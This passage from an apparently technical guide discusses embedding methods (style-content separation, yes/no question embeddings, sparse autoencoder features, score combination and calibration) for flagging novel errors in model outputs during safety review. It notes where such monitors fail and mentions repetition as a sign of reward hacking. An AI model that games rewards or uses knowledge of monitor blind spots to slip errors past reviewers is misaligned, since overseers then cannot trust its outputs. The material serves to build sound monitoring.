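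Rivera Soto and colleagues describe several ways to train style encoders, such as matching texts by the same author, using synthetic pairs that separate style from topic, and masking content words. These methods do not fully remove content. Wibisono and Wang (*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, 2026) wrote short positive and negative reviews of foods and drinks. A classifier could tell food reviews from drink reviews using the vectors from two existing style encoders, with 97% accuracy for one and 96% for the other, where guessing would give 50%.

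Wibisono and Wang instead train a network to turn an embedding a into a content vector u and a style vector v, while a decoder G rebuilds a from both. If c and c′ are two contents and s and s′ two styles, training reduces three main losses:

- Reconstruction: E‖G(u, v) − a‖²
- Content: E‖u(c, s) − u(c, s′)‖²
- Style: E‖v(c, s) − v(c′, s)‖²

The content loss is low if the content vector u changes little when the style changes, and the style loss is low if the style vector v changes little when the content changes. A reconstruction loss stops the network from lowering both by discarding information. An optional fourth loss encourages every content vector to be compatible with every style vector. Wibisono and Wang prove that the separation is perfect if the three main losses are zero, content and style are independent, and certain other assumptions hold.

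On the food and drink reviews, the method separated content from style almost perfectly. The content vector predicted the kind of item with 100% accuracy and the style with 53%, while the style vector predicted the kind of item with 52% accuracy and the style with 100%.

The method failed on 20,000 news headlines because the learned "style" mostly captured grammatical skeleton. Llama 3.1 8B had written the training pairs, and its instructions for writing a headline in the same style were to preserve the grammatical skeleton and change the subject, so the network learned a much narrower idea of style than Wibisono and Wang wanted. When they combined the content of a headline about a court ruling on gerrymandering with another headline's style, the result no longer mentioned the ruling: "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City".

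A review team could have the same problem. If "style" covers only grammar, the content vector still holds tone and vocabulary, which can cause false alarms. Some grammar also carries meaning, so a separator might treat the difference between "take" and "do not take" as style. In a third experiment, on restaurant reviews, a complaint about very salty chicken became mildly positive on average after the network gave it the styles of 100 other reviews.

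Other corrections are an information bottleneck in a reward model, subtracting a background distance, and contrastive retraining on altered facts. In Adeola's tests, this retraining raised the average similarity of texts with the same content in different styles from 0.79 to 0.96.

### Answers to set questions and sparse features

A team can also describe outputs by properties it chooses. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) builds an embedding from a language model's answers to yes/no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the medical example, the questions might be:

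1. Does the answer recommend levothyroxine?
2. Does it give the dose in milligrams?
3. Is the dose far above the usual range for that drug?

The familiar answer and Output A both get (1, 1, 1), so their distance is 0. Output B gets (0, 1, 0), which differs on two questions, so B ranks first, as a reviewer would want. But as with a classifier's labels, an invented guideline would not change the distance unless one of the questions was about citations.

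The number of questions varies widely. The 2024 paper needed only 29 to predict brain responses to language better than an older set of 985 features did. But asking 100 questions about each of 1,000 outputs requires 100,000 answers from a language model. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) reduces this computation by training a smaller model to predict the answers.

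*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) builds on that framework with four sets of questions, from 213 general ones to 13,914 specific ones. Going from 3,462 questions to the largest set improved performance only slightly. The paper's smaller model predicts the answers from an ordinary encoder's embedding. If that encoder gives two doses nearly the same embedding, the predicted answers will probably be the same too. A team interested in small factual changes should therefore have a language model answer at least the most important questions from the text itself.

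Sparse autoencoders provide many properties without anyone writing questions. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass each text through Llama 3.3 70B and convert the model's hidden states into 65,536 features, keeping each feature's highest value across the text. Another language model labels each feature using phrases that do and do not activate it. A designer can then drop features with labels about tone or formatting and keep those about medicines and doses.

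In a test on 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, the selected features grouped the paragraphs by each property more precisely than ordinary embeddings, which grouped them by topic. The features can also capture what an output does, not just what it is about. A search for a model stuck in a repetitive loop returned a text about loops when it used ordinary embeddings, and a text that repeated itself when it used the sparse features.

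Comparing datasets this way cost between an eighth and a half as much as using language models alone, but more than using ordinary embeddings. Jiang and colleagues warn that the features depend on the autoencoder's training data and were not designed for measuring similarity. About 4,000 of the features had no label, possibly because the supplier had removed many related to harmful content, which could be the ones a safety reviewer needs most.

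### Errors that look like style

Removing style can hide an error when the style is part of the error. In Kaliutau's edits, for example, the choice between "may" and "will" changes both the tone and what a patient is promised. Unusual formatting can show that a model has copied a table incorrectly, and heavy repetition can be a sign of reward hacking. A plain rewrite might remove all of these features.

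A team should repeat the crossed test after any correction and include errors of this kind. The correction has succeeded only if the wording effect falls by a larger proportion than the content effect. If the spread within groups stays the same while the wording effect drops from 3.0 to 0.3 and the content effect from 0.5 to 0.05, the correction has made the score worse at finding new errors. It is safer to keep the original text and its uncorrected score alongside the corrected one.

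### Combining several spaces

The simplest way to combine spaces is to join their vectors. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) does this with two sentence encoders and computes the cosine between the joined vectors. If both original vectors have length 1, the result is the average of the two cosines. An encoder whose cosines range from 0.1 to 0.9 then affects the ranking much more than one whose cosines range from 0.75 to 0.95. Combining different kinds of space can still help. Jiang and colleagues searched for texts with a given property and got better results from sparse features and ordinary embeddings together than from either alone.

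Separate scores are often more useful to a reviewer than a combined one, because a difference between them suggests why an output looks new. Suppose one score comes from a sentence encoder and the other from questions about drugs, doses and units. Output A would probably score high on the encoder and low on the questions, which suggests a reworded known error that can wait. Output B would probably score low on the encoder and high on the questions, which suggests a new error in familiar wording that someone should read soon. If both scores are low, the output may be familiar or may contain an error that neither space captures, so reviewers should still read a few such outputs at random.

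Comparing scores in this way requires calibrating each one separately, because their scales are unrelated. If an MD of 900 were added to a cosine distance of 0.08, the cosine distance would have almost no effect on the sum. As when comparing two encoders, each score can be converted to the percentage of held-out familiar outputs that score lower. If the MD is higher than 60% of them and the cosine distance is higher than 97%, the cosine distance is the more unusual of the two. The calibration has to be repeated as the reference set grows, because nearest-neighbour distances tend to shrink when there are more neighbours.

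Using more spaces also causes more false alarms if a high score in any one of them is enough to flag an output. If five independent scores each flag 1% of familiar outputs, about 4.9% of those outputs get at least one flag. To reduce the total to 1%, each score can flag only about 0.2%. In a held-out set of 500 outputs, 0.2% is one output, which is too few to set a score's cutoff reliably.
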